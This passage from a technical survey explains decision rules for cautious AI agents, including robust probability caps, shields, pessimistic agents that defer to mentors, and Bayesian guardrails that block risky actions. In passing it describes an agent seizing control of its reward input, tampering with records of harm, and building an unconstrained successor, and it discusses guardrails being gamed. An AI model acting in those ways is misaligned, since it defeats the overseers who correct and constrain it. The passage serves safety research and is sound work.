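from the boundary, where *r* is the 2-Wasserstein radius. At a cap of 1 in 1,000, this is 31.6 times the radius, the same multiple as in the Cantelli calculation. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, used a margin of this kind to train a simulated drone to copy an expert that flew in a circle at the edge of a forbidden area. The drone trained with the margin left the expert's path near the boundary and stayed out, while drones trained by the standard method strayed in. The evidence is limited, because Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show the flight paths without reporting how often each drone strayed, and they chose the radius by trial.

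Designers can sometimes avoid the approximation. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) calculates the exact worst-case probability of a collision, which lets a robot plan routes through cluttered spaces. For moment sets, the 2018 Wasserstein paper reports that the CVaR version is exact if the designer scales the constraints optimally.

### Hazards that may be linked

An agent can know the probability of each hazard and still not know the probability of harm, because it does not know how the hazards are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hazard has a probability of 0.45 and another 0.25. Suppose either would cause harm.

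| How the hazards are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| The less likely one occurs only alongside the other | 0.45 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59 |
| Never occur together | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

An agent that does not know the relationship must use 0.70 to be sure of staying under its cap.

Independence matters less when the hazards are rare and either one alone would cause harm. If two hazards each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is 0.001999 if they are independent and 0.002 at most. Independence matters a great deal when harm requires both failures, as in a system with a backup. If the main breakers and the backup each fail 1 time in 1,000, both fail together 1 time in 1,000,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 time in 1,000 if whatever disables the breakers always disables the backup too. In model C, the failures are linked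 in this way because the backup relies on the software that the patch removes, so an agent that multiplied the two failure rates would be assuming that model C is false.

The number of combinations doubles with every added hazard, so the exact worst case takes too long to calculate when there are many. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound, which is somewhat higher than the worst case but much faster to find. If the bound is below the cap, the worst case must be too. The agent will sometimes reject an acceptable action, because the bound can exceed the cap when the worst case does not. Researchers have used bounds of this kind to decide whether to block a language-model agent's action before it happens.

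### Robust caps in simulated tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested a robust cap on a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand, with solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and an electric car. They used reinforcement learning, training a program by trial and error with a reward for keeping costs low. The car was supposed to be at least 80 per cent charged when it left each day, and the house was supposed to stay at a comfortable temperature. The cap allowed undercharging or discomfort to exceed a set amount in at most 10 per cent of weeks.

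Over a test year, only the robust controller and a set of handwritten rules, out of five controllers, met the charging target every day and stayed within both caps. The robust controller cost 8.6 per cent less than the rules. But the robust cap contributed little to this success. The controller also had a guard that forced the car to charge whenever it might otherwise miss the target. With this guard, the car still met the target every day when Yuan and colleagues removed the robust part of the training.

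To see what the constraints did by themselves, they switched off the part of the guard that protected the car's charge.

| Constraint used in training | Share of weeks over the limit (cap: 0.10) | Days a year with an undercharged car | Annual cost (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.654 | 288 | 2,883 |
| Chance | 0.177 | 245 | 2,997 |
| Chance, with a stricter budget for robustness | 0.090 | 205 | 3,028 |
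| Full robust method | 0.127 | 214 | 3,143 |

Limiting only the average did very badly. The stricter budget brought the rate below the cap, but the full method, which also trained on deliberately difficult driving schedules, went over it. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. A controller with a fixed penalty for undercharging and no constraint had a rate of only 0.062, although it undercharged the car on 258 days. The experiment is good evidence against limiting only the average, but weaker evidence that a robust constraint keeps the rate below the cap in practice.

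There is also a gap between the training method and the proof behind it. Yuan and colleagues prove that the robust cap holds if

average harm ≤ *d* − *rL* − *B*/√ε

where *r* is the radius, *L* measures how quickly harm changes with circumstances, and *B* is half the range of possible harm. At a cap of 0.10, the last term is about 1.6 times the whole range. No controller could satisfy this condition unless *d* was so high that harm could never exceed it anyway. In training, they replace *B* with the standard deviation of the harm observed so far. This makes the constraint usable, but the proof no longer guarantees the cap.

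Lu and Yi obtained a firmer guarantee in a smaller problem. Their agent controlled a battery on a simulated electricity grid and had to keep the chance of excessive overloading below 15 per cent. It tracked how much more overloading it could allow and used the swapped Kullback–Leibler sets to calculate the worst-case chance of exceeding that amount. With 1,500 simulated outcomes for each action in each state, it found an acceptable policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best possible policy in every trial.

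They compared it with a method that limited average overloading to 15 per cent of the threshold. An average that low means the chance of exceeding the threshold can't be above 15 per cent, so the method is safe, but it rejects many policies that would have met the cap. With up to 10,000 outcomes per action, it found no acceptable policy. With exact knowledge of the grid, its best result was only about 0.2 per cent worse than the best policy that met the cap. Limiting the probability directly therefore helped mainly by reducing the amount of data needed. Yuan and colleagues' expectation constraint was too loose, because it allowed average harm to reach the threshold, and the controller exceeded the threshold in most weeks.

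*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) enforces the cap with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while another program learns the task. The researchers used up to 20,000 samples per action to estimate a range for each relevant probability, and built the shield to keep the chance of harm below the cap for every value in those ranges. In versions of three simulated tasks, including the game Pacman, these shields met their safety targets. Shields based only on the observed frequencies often missed the targets when there was little data, although they tended to earn high rewards. Each safety figure came from 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to check a cap as low as 1 in 1,000.

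Robust rules tend to do better when conditions change. In *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) trained rules for scheduling power plants and staff, using a Wasserstein set of distributions around past data. The robust rules were more conservative when the test conditions matched the training data. When conditions differed, they cut total costs by up to 76.5 per cent compared with a conventional method that learns to copy past optimal decisions. Some of this saving may have come from the new training method rather than from robustness, because the conventional rules had neither.

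### Severity and gain

A cap on the chance of harm does not depend on how bad the harm is. Suppose the agent has nobody to ask and uses the earlier range of 0.001 to 0.05 for the weight on model C. The highest chance of disaster from ACT is then about 1 in 2,000, which is below the cap of 1 in 1,000. ACT is also worth 0.45 at the original weights, so the agent installs the patch. A maxmin agent with the same range would abstain, because ACT is worth −1.55 when model C has a weight of 0.05. The robust cap is less cautious here because it allows a chance of disaster of up to 1 in 1,000, while ACT loses value on average once that chance is above 1 in 5,000.

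The cap can also block actions that are clearly worthwhile. If a patch would save 100 instead of 1, and its chance of causing the same blackout was at most 1 in 500, it would be worth at least 90 under every distribution in the set, but the agent would still have to reject it.

Choosing a cap requires a judgment similar to putting a value on a disaster, although supporters can argue that caps avoid the need for such a value, which may be impossible to set credibly. For an action that gains 1, an expected-value maximiser would use a cap of 1 in 1,000 if a disaster meant a loss of 1,000. The better argument for a cap may be that other people would suffer the blackout, and they might reasonably want a limit on the risk that does not rise whenever the utility stands to save more money.

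A limit on CVaR partly accounts for severity. At the original weights, the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes from ACT have an average loss of about 549. If the blackout were ten times worse, this figure would be ten times higher, while the chance of a blackout would stay the same. But to set the limit, the designer would have to put a value on the disaster after all.

### Small risks that add up

Capping the risk of each action does little to limit the total risk. If every action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent after 100 actions and 63 per cent after 1,000. As with multiplier preferences, an agent could also get around the cap by dividing a forbidden action into stages. A change with a 1 in 250 chance of causing a blackout would exceed the cap, but five stages with a 1 in 1,250 chance each would all be allowed.

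The remedy is to cap the total chance of harm from everything the agent does over a long period. The simplest way is to divide the allowance equally among its actions. To keep the total at or below 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 actions, each action could have a chance of harm of at most 1 in 1,000,000. This works however the risks are related, but it wastes much of the allowance if most actions are harmless.

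Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield divides the allowance more flexibly. The agent starts with a "violation budget" equal to the cap and assigns a new budget to each situation that its next action could lead to. The average of these budgets, under the worst distribution in the set, must not exceed the current one. With a budget of 0.001, for example, the agent could take an action with at most a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a situation with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, if every other outcome was completely safe.

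A risk budget for one agent may not be enough if a company runs many copies. A thousand copies that each kept their total chance of causing a disaster to 1 in 1,000 could together have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one, so the copies would have to share one budget.

### When no action passes

The patch example assumes that ABSTAIN is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that leaving the old software in place has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the same blackout. ABSTAIN would then fail a cap of 1 in 1,000. ASK would fail too, because the agent would keep the old software under model C. ACT already fails, so the agent would have no permitted action.

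A wide ambiguity set can have the same effect even when one option is safe. If the agent put a total variation set of radius 0.01 around each action, the worst-case chance of disaster would be at least 1 per cent for every action, including ABSTAIN. The designer could exempt ABSTAIN from the test, but would need a good reason to believe that doing nothing is safe.

Lu and Yi's algorithm returns "unresolved" if it can't find an acceptable policy. In one version of Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not build a robust shield when they had too few samples. Stopping there is sensible during planning, because people can still collect more data or reconsider the cap. But an agent already running the grid has to do something in the meantime, even if that means leaving the old software in place.

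The designer therefore needs to decide in advance what the agent should do when every action exceeds the cap. One option is to choose the action with the lowest worst-case chance of harm and break ties by expected value. With the risky old software, that chance would be 1 in 500 for ASK and ABSTAIN and 1 in 100 for ACT. The agent would break the tie by asking the engineer, since the answer might allow it to replace the old software safely.

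## Worst-case planning with theories learned from data

An agent can keep a Bayesian posterior over theories, set aside those that the data have made too improbable, and judge each action by the most pessimistic theory left. This is a compromise between averaging over models A, B and C, as a Bayesian would, and planning for model C forever, as a maxmin agent that admits every weighting would. The cut-off is hard to choose. In the patch example, a small change to it switches the agent from installing the patch to not installing it.

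### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans this way. Like AIXI, it tries to collect reward and can consider a vast range of possible worlds, including ones in which the same situation never comes up twice. At each step:

1. The agent updates its posterior and ranks its models of the world from most to least probable.
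2. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share, β.
3. For every plan it could follow, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model it has kept.
4. It follows the plan for which that figure is highest, unless it defers to a mentor.

With the usual weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the agent at the utility would choose as follows.

| β | Models kept | Worst value of ACT | Worst value of ASK | Worst value of ABSTAIN | Choice |
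|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0 | ACT |
| 0.95 | A, B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | ACT |
| 0.995 | A, B, C | −49 | −0.1 | 0 | ABSTAIN |

At β = 0.95, the agent ignores model C because A and B already have a combined weight of 0.99. It then installs the patch without asking the engineer, although an ordinary Bayesian with the same weights would ask first. C accounts for about 91 per cent of the probability of disaster, so dropping it can make a "95 per cent pessimistic" agent less cautious than one that averages over all the models. The size of the possible loss has no effect on which models the agent keeps.

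No value of β leads this agent to ask, because the fee makes asking slightly worse than the best alternative in every row.

Evidence can change this agent's decision, which it could not do if the agent admitted every weighting. With β = 0.995, the weight on C falls below 0.005 after 70 comparable patches without a disaster, and the agent drops C from its set. A single extra record therefore raises the worst value of ACT abruptly from −49 to about 0.5, though by then a Bayesian would also value ACT at about 0.7.

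### Deferring to a mentor

A worst-case planner avoids trying new things, so it might never discover a better plan. Cohen and Hutter therefore give their agent a mentor, who can be a person or a program that people already trust. Unlike the engineer in the patch example, who only supplies information, the mentor chooses the action.

The agent keeps a second posterior, over models of how the mentor behaves, and updates it whenever the mentor makes a choice. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one mentor model from their posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The agent defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

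Because the agent draws from the whole posterior, it can notice that a mentor might do much better than its worst case suggests. This could eventually keep the agent from abstaining too often, but it may take a long time when the possible loss is huge. Suppose the agent rescales the patch's payoffs so that a blackout scores 0 and a successful installation scores 1. ABSTAIN then scores 0.9998, so a mentor who installed the patch could add only 0.0002. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the random amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If β = 0.995 and the agent expects the mentor to install the patch under A or B, the agent would defer about once in 10,000 decisions. A designer could make the agent defer sooner by making small random amounts more likely.

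Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero. They assume that the agent's models include the true world and the true mentor, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Roughly, the proof works because every model that stays near the top of the ranking comes to predict accurately the results of the actions the agent actually takes, so the worst case among those models is eventually not much worse than reality.

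The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. They suspect that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, which a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use.

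Matching the mentor in the long run does not by itself rule out a catastrophe, because Cohen and Hutter compare the two from whatever situation the agent has ended up in. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. If it enters Hell, every later action is equally bad, so from then on it does as well as any mentor could. Similarly, an agent that had blacked out the region could still match the mentor from that point on.

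### Events that have never happened before

Protection against that kind of mistake comes from Cohen and Hutter's other main result. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as overwriting the breaker software across a whole region at once. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to make E happen. Either the mentor does it first or nobody does. The probability of this is at least

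1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w)

where w is the prior weight on the true model of the world. To see what c_E means, imagine a "twin" of the true model that makes identical predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The constant c_E is the twin's prior weight divided by w, so the denominator is simply the prior weight on the twin.

In the proof, the true model and its twin make the same predictions until E happens, so evidence before then cannot change the ratio of their weights. The true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the twin's weight is too. If the twin's weight stays above 1 − β, the agent must keep the twin in its set, because the models it drops have a combined weight below 1 − β. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case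 value of 0, defers to the mentor.

The designer does not have to define E or even think of it, but some program must be able to recognise E from the history and the proposed action. That program must run within the time and memory limits that also determine which models the agent considers. For example, a program could recognise the kind of action that carries a 1 in 100 risk of causing a blackout, such as installing a certain patch. The theorem can therefore cover that action, even though no program can tell in advance whether the patch will cause a blackout this time.

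β may have to be very close to 1. If the twin has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs β = 0.99999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. At β = 0.995, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. The true model's twin would gain weight in proportion, as long as the mentor did not cause E.

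Every action is unprecedented in some respect, if only because nobody has taken it at that exact moment. The agent can still act because the twins for such contrived events have very little prior weight, and most of them fall outside the share β. As β rises, the share includes more twins, so the agent avoids more disasters. It also avoids more novel events that are harmless, because the theorem applies to good events as much as to bad ones.

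If a program can recognise the actions that the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one of them goes to zero as β approaches 1. This result does not cover dangerous actions that a reckless mentor might take.

Cohen and Hutter also hope pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose people in an office type in the agent's rewards. One model might predict reward from the number typed, and another from how satisfied the people in the office are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to see which model is right. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would expect little reward from taking over, because the second model predicts a low one. They offer this as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter.

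### Pessimism from a single posterior

An agent may be able to get much of this caution without a worst-case rule. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an agent that maximises ordinary expected value with one Bayesian mixture of models. The actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has been receiving high rewards for a while, it can gain little by trying something new and, according to its models, could lose a lot.

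The agent hands control to a mentor when the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,999, a 1 in 1,000 probability that reward will be −L from now on is enough to trigger the handover. The mixture always includes models in which some simple new event leads to −L forever, and past data cannot rule them out if the event has not yet happened. These models play the same role as the twins in the earlier proof. They also address the problem in Wyeth and Hutter's example, where a worst-case agent took a deadly risk because none of its models allowed a reward below 1.

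The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times so that it can learn from them. At step *t*, it starts a spell of mentor control with probability *t*^(−1/3), which is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The 2020 agent had no such limit, learned from only one mentor, and had a looser safety bound that also depended on the environment's complexity.

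For safety, the agent is never the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. If recognising an event takes 10 more bits, L must be about 1,000 times larger. Ebtekar and Cohen's upper limit on how often the agent hands over for safety rises in the same proportion. A designer who wants protection against more complicated disasters may therefore have to accept far more interruptions.

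No computer can run this agent exactly. Like its predecessor, it can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that requires abilities its mentors lack. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that its mentors might be unable to stop that successor.

### Asking for help without a posterior

Both agents need a posterior over an enormous class of models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell do without one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Their agent compares each new situation with those in which a mentor has already shown it what to do, and asks for help when the situation is too unfamiliar. They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with any loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the two.

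The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over all T steps. This chance is the product of its chances of avoiding a catastrophe at each step, given that it has avoided one so far. The usual goal, a low average loss per step, would not rule out a catastrophe.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate or accept that, in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless, the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero as T grows. So does the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor, added up over the whole run.

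The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and chooses its own actions from there, so an agent that enters Hell no longer counts as a success. But learning can be extremely slow. With *n* features describing each situation, the bound on total regret over *T* steps grows roughly as T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). With 10 features, halving the bound on average regret would take about 4 million times as many steps.

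Removing the posterior therefore replaces one demanding assumption with another. The agent would need a measure of similarity that separates a power grid with a hidden dependency, as in model C, from one without it, even though the two may look almost identical.

### A committee of theories

A guardrail is a program that checks the actions another agent proposes and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that applies a robust cap on the chance of harm, using a set of theories taken from the posterior.

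They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes, it may approve a disastrous action because the correct member is in the minority. If it instead uses the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the danger, because the correct member's estimate is never higher than that. Real theories differ in how plausible they are, so the guardrail needs a rule for which theories to include.

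Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight. They count a theory as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Model | Weight | Combined weight down to this model | Ratio | Chance of disaster from ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

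At α = 0.05, the credible set contains A and B. The highest chance of disaster from ACT under either is 1 in 10,000, which is below the earlier cap of 1 in 1,000, so the guardrail allows ACT. At α = 0.005, the set also includes C, which raises the highest chance to 1 in 100, so the guardrail blocks ACT. ASK is allowed in both cases and still has the highest expected value, so α affects the choice only when nobody is there to ask.

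### Why the true theory stays in the set

The guardrail's guarantee depends on the correct theory remaining on the committee. Suppose α is less than δ × P(truth), where P(truth) is the true theory's prior weight and δ is the chance of failure that the designer will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the credible set at every step. It follows that

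P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) in the credible set

for every action at every step.

The proof uses the number 1 divided by the posterior weight on the truth. This number can rise when the data happen to be misleading, but on average it does not. Suppose a coin is fair, and there are two theories, one that it is fair and one that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, each with a starting weight of one half. The number starts at 2. After one toss, it is 2.8 if the coin lands heads and 1.2 if it lands tails. Because the coin is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

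Bengio and colleagues compare the number to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that the price ever rises twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could buy the share, wait for the rise and make money on average. In the same way, the posterior weight on the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than that floor, the true theory qualifies as long as its weight stays above the floor, because the combined weight that the rule compares it with is never more than 1.

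This argument does not require independent observations, so it covers an agent whose own actions affect what it sees next. However, the designer must choose α without knowing P(truth). Model C has a prior weight of 0.01, so if it is true, α = 0.005 gives a guarantee with a probability of less than one half. A 95 per cent guarantee would need α below 0.0005. In related work on learning from a demonstrator, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, which the designer has to estimate.

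The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the theories. Suppose model C were split into ten versions, each with a weight of 0.001. At α = 0.005, none would be credible, and the guardrail would approve the patch even though their combined weight had not changed. Cohen and Hutter's rule handles this split better, because at β = 0.995 the agent would need six of the ten versions to reach its share and would still plan for the danger. Bengio and colleagues' theorem also accounts for the split, since P(truth) is then ten times smaller and α must be too. But a designer who had fixed α in advance could miss this.

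If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler test. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and chance of harm, then uses that theory's estimate of the chance of harm. For the patch, this is model C, so the guardrail blocks ACT without anyone choosing α. Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true chance of harm. They do not show how many observations this takes, which is a serious gap when the first mistake could be catastrophic.

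This kind of guardrail might also help when an agent could tamper with the evidence of harm. Two theories might differ only in whether they define "harm" as actual harm or as a record of harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so with a small enough α both are likely to stay in the credible set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail could block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

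### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated bandit with 10 arms. Each arm has a string of ten 0s and 1s that the agent can see. A single hidden string of the same length determines the rewards for all the arms. An arm's average reward is the number of positions at which both its string and the hidden string have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Because the arms share the hidden string, the agent can learn something about the other arms from every reward.

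If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is near the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes to compare four rejection rules at several caps on the chance of an explosion.

| Estimate of harm used by the rule | Deaths and reward |
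|---|---|
| The true chance of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no deaths with a strict cap, but many with a cap of 0.1 |
| The average over the posterior | No deaths with a strict cap; frequent deaths and generally less reward than the first rule with looser caps |
| The highest estimate in the credible set | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward; with α near 1, frequent deaths |
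| The simpler test for independent observations | About as cautious as the credible set with a low α |

Even perfect knowledge did not keep the agent safe when the cap was 0.1, because a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a total risk of about 93 per cent.

With middling values of α, planning for the worst theory in the credible set did about as well as averaging over theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule to a plain average. However, the test favoured averaging, because the researchers drew each hidden string uniformly at random and the agent started with exactly that uniform prior. A worst-case rule should help more when the prior is badly wrong, but the researchers did not test that case.

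They also measured how often the highest estimate in the credible set was at least as high as the true chance of an explosion. In this test, the agent picked arms at random, and there were no rejections or deaths. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden strings had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is above zero only if α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the actual frequency was much higher than the guaranteed minimum.

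When α was large, however, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true chance of exploding was 0.5. The good average came from the safer arms. A designer who checked only how often the estimates erred on the safe side could therefore approve a guardrail that fails on the actions it most needs to block.

### Overcaution and intractability

Lowering α fixes the underestimates but makes the guardrail reject almost everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still treat a harmless action as harmful, much like the twins that protect Cohen and Hutter's agent from unprecedented disasters. Nobody can tell from the data which of these theories is a false alarm until someone takes the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but this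 would work only for actions the mentor is willing to try.

The second major problem is computation, because exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for any rich class of theories. The credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, since the guardrail also has to search it for the most alarming theory before each action. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple models. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to do both the estimation and the search. But an agent might then learn to find actions whose danger the networks underestimate, and nobody knows how large a safety margin would prevent this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single posterior estimate with a conservative threshold for the guardrail on a later design, the Scientist AI predictor.

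A full theory of the world may also be too large to work with, so Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong. These bounds also require a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability, without manually labelling huge numbers of examples.

A short list of theories makes the answer easier to compute but may omit the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent's only theories are that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, and at those extremes the credible set contains only one theory, which is wrong. The agent at the utility has a similar problem if someone has tampered with the patch and model D is not on its list, because no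 choice of α or β can then bring model D into the set.

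## Whether worst-case rules waste information or contradict themselves over time

An agent that plans for the worst may refuse to pay for useful information, and may sometimes even pay to avoid free information. It may also choose a plan and later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Critics see this behavior as evidence that worst-case rules are irrational. Several remedies exist, but most lose some other desirable property.

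### Refusing to pay for an answer

A maxmin agent that allows every weighting of models A, B and C would not pay the engineer's fee of 0.1, because under model C it would abstain anyway. A Bayesian agent with the original weights and a regret-minimising agent would both pay it.

The maxmin agent refuses to pay the engineer only because its credal set includes weightings that make model C almost certain. If the engineer charged nothing, asking would be worth at least 0, and the agent would be indifferent between asking and abstaining. If model C's weight were capped at 0.05, the agent would pay up to 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the Bayesian.

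### When an agent would rather not look

In other cases, a maxmin agent prefers not to see free information. Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on heads costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. At a chance of 0.4, the bet loses 6 cents on average, so the agent declines it. It also declines the same bet on tails, because the chance of tails could be 0.4 too.

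Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent gets, and it must accept or decline before seeing how the fair coin lands. Its chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the mystery coin's bias, so accepting is worth 5 cents and the agent accepts. If it saw the result first, it would know which bet it had and would decline. An agent that foresees this expects to gain 5 cents if it doesn't look and nothing if it does, so it would pay up to 5 cents to avoid looking.

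A Bayesian agent would never prefer to turn down free evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) sets out a proof of this that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent that learns the answer to a question before acting can choose the best action for each possible answer. An agent that does not learn it must choose one action for all the answers, so its average payoff cannot be higher. The proof assumes that learning leaves the options and payoffs unchanged, so it does not cover cases such as hearing the ending of a detective novel before reading it, which can make the book less enjoyable.

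The proof also relies on using the same distribution throughout, but the maxmin agent uses a different worst case for each answer. It assumes a 0.4 chance of heads when it holds the bet on heads and a 0.6 chance of heads when it holds the bet on tails, although no single bias is bad for both bets.

### Dilation

Before the agent sees how the fair coin landed, its chance of winning is exactly one half. Afterwards, it is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, whichever side came up. When a belief becomes less precise whatever the agent learns, philosophers and statisticians call it dilation.

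Bradley and Steele describe a more extreme case. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent does not know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn and a marble is drawn from it, so the chance of black is one half. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1 before the agent learns the urn and between −1 and 3 afterwards. A maxmin agent would refuse the bet after learning the urn, so it would give up almost 1 to avoid learning it.

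They compare the credal set to a committee. Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is certain that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black were in charge, she would want to know which urn it is, because she could then bet on X and decline on Y, a plan she values at 1.5. Mr White would also want to know, so that he could do the opposite. But a committee that follows maxmin would decline the bet on either urn, since one member would always expect to lose. Both members can foresee this, so they agree that the committee should not find out.

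The agent at the utility could have the same problem. Suppose long records show that one kind of patch causes a disaster 15 times in 100,000. The controllers in this region are equally likely to come from either of two suppliers, and the records do not show how the failures divide between them. ACT is then worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the agent learns which supplier it is, the chance of disaster could be anything from 0 to 30 in 100,000, and ACT could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1. A maxmin agent would then abstain, so it would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid finding out. A robust cap can have the same effect. With a cap of 1 in 5,000, the agent could install the patch before it learned the supplier's name but not afterwards.

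Dilation occurs when an answer moves the agent from known odds to unknown odds. The engineer's answer in the original example cannot cause dilation, because each of models A, B and C gives a single probability of disaster.

James Joyce holds that imprecise beliefs are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", which suggests that dilation need not be a mistake. The agent has good records for controllers in general but none for either supplier separately, so a wider range seems to describe its evidence accurately. This plausibly defends the belief, but it does not explain why an agent should pay to avoid learning a supplier's name.

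Whether an agent wastes free information depends on its decision rule. Bradley and Steele prove that an agent following maximality is always permitted to accept free information, though it is sometimes also permitted to pay to avoid it. After learning which urn it is, this agent could either bet or decline, and it cannot predict which it will do. By Mrs Black's estimate, learning could therefore be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5, compared with 1 for not learning, so neither option is clearly better. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for credal sets can do better. A designer could also require the agent to accept free information whenever the rule permits it.

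### Declining a guaranteed gain

Permissive rules have a different weakness. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers an agent whose probability of rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. The agent knows it will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that its beliefs about rain will not change between them.

| | Rain | No rain | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
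| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |

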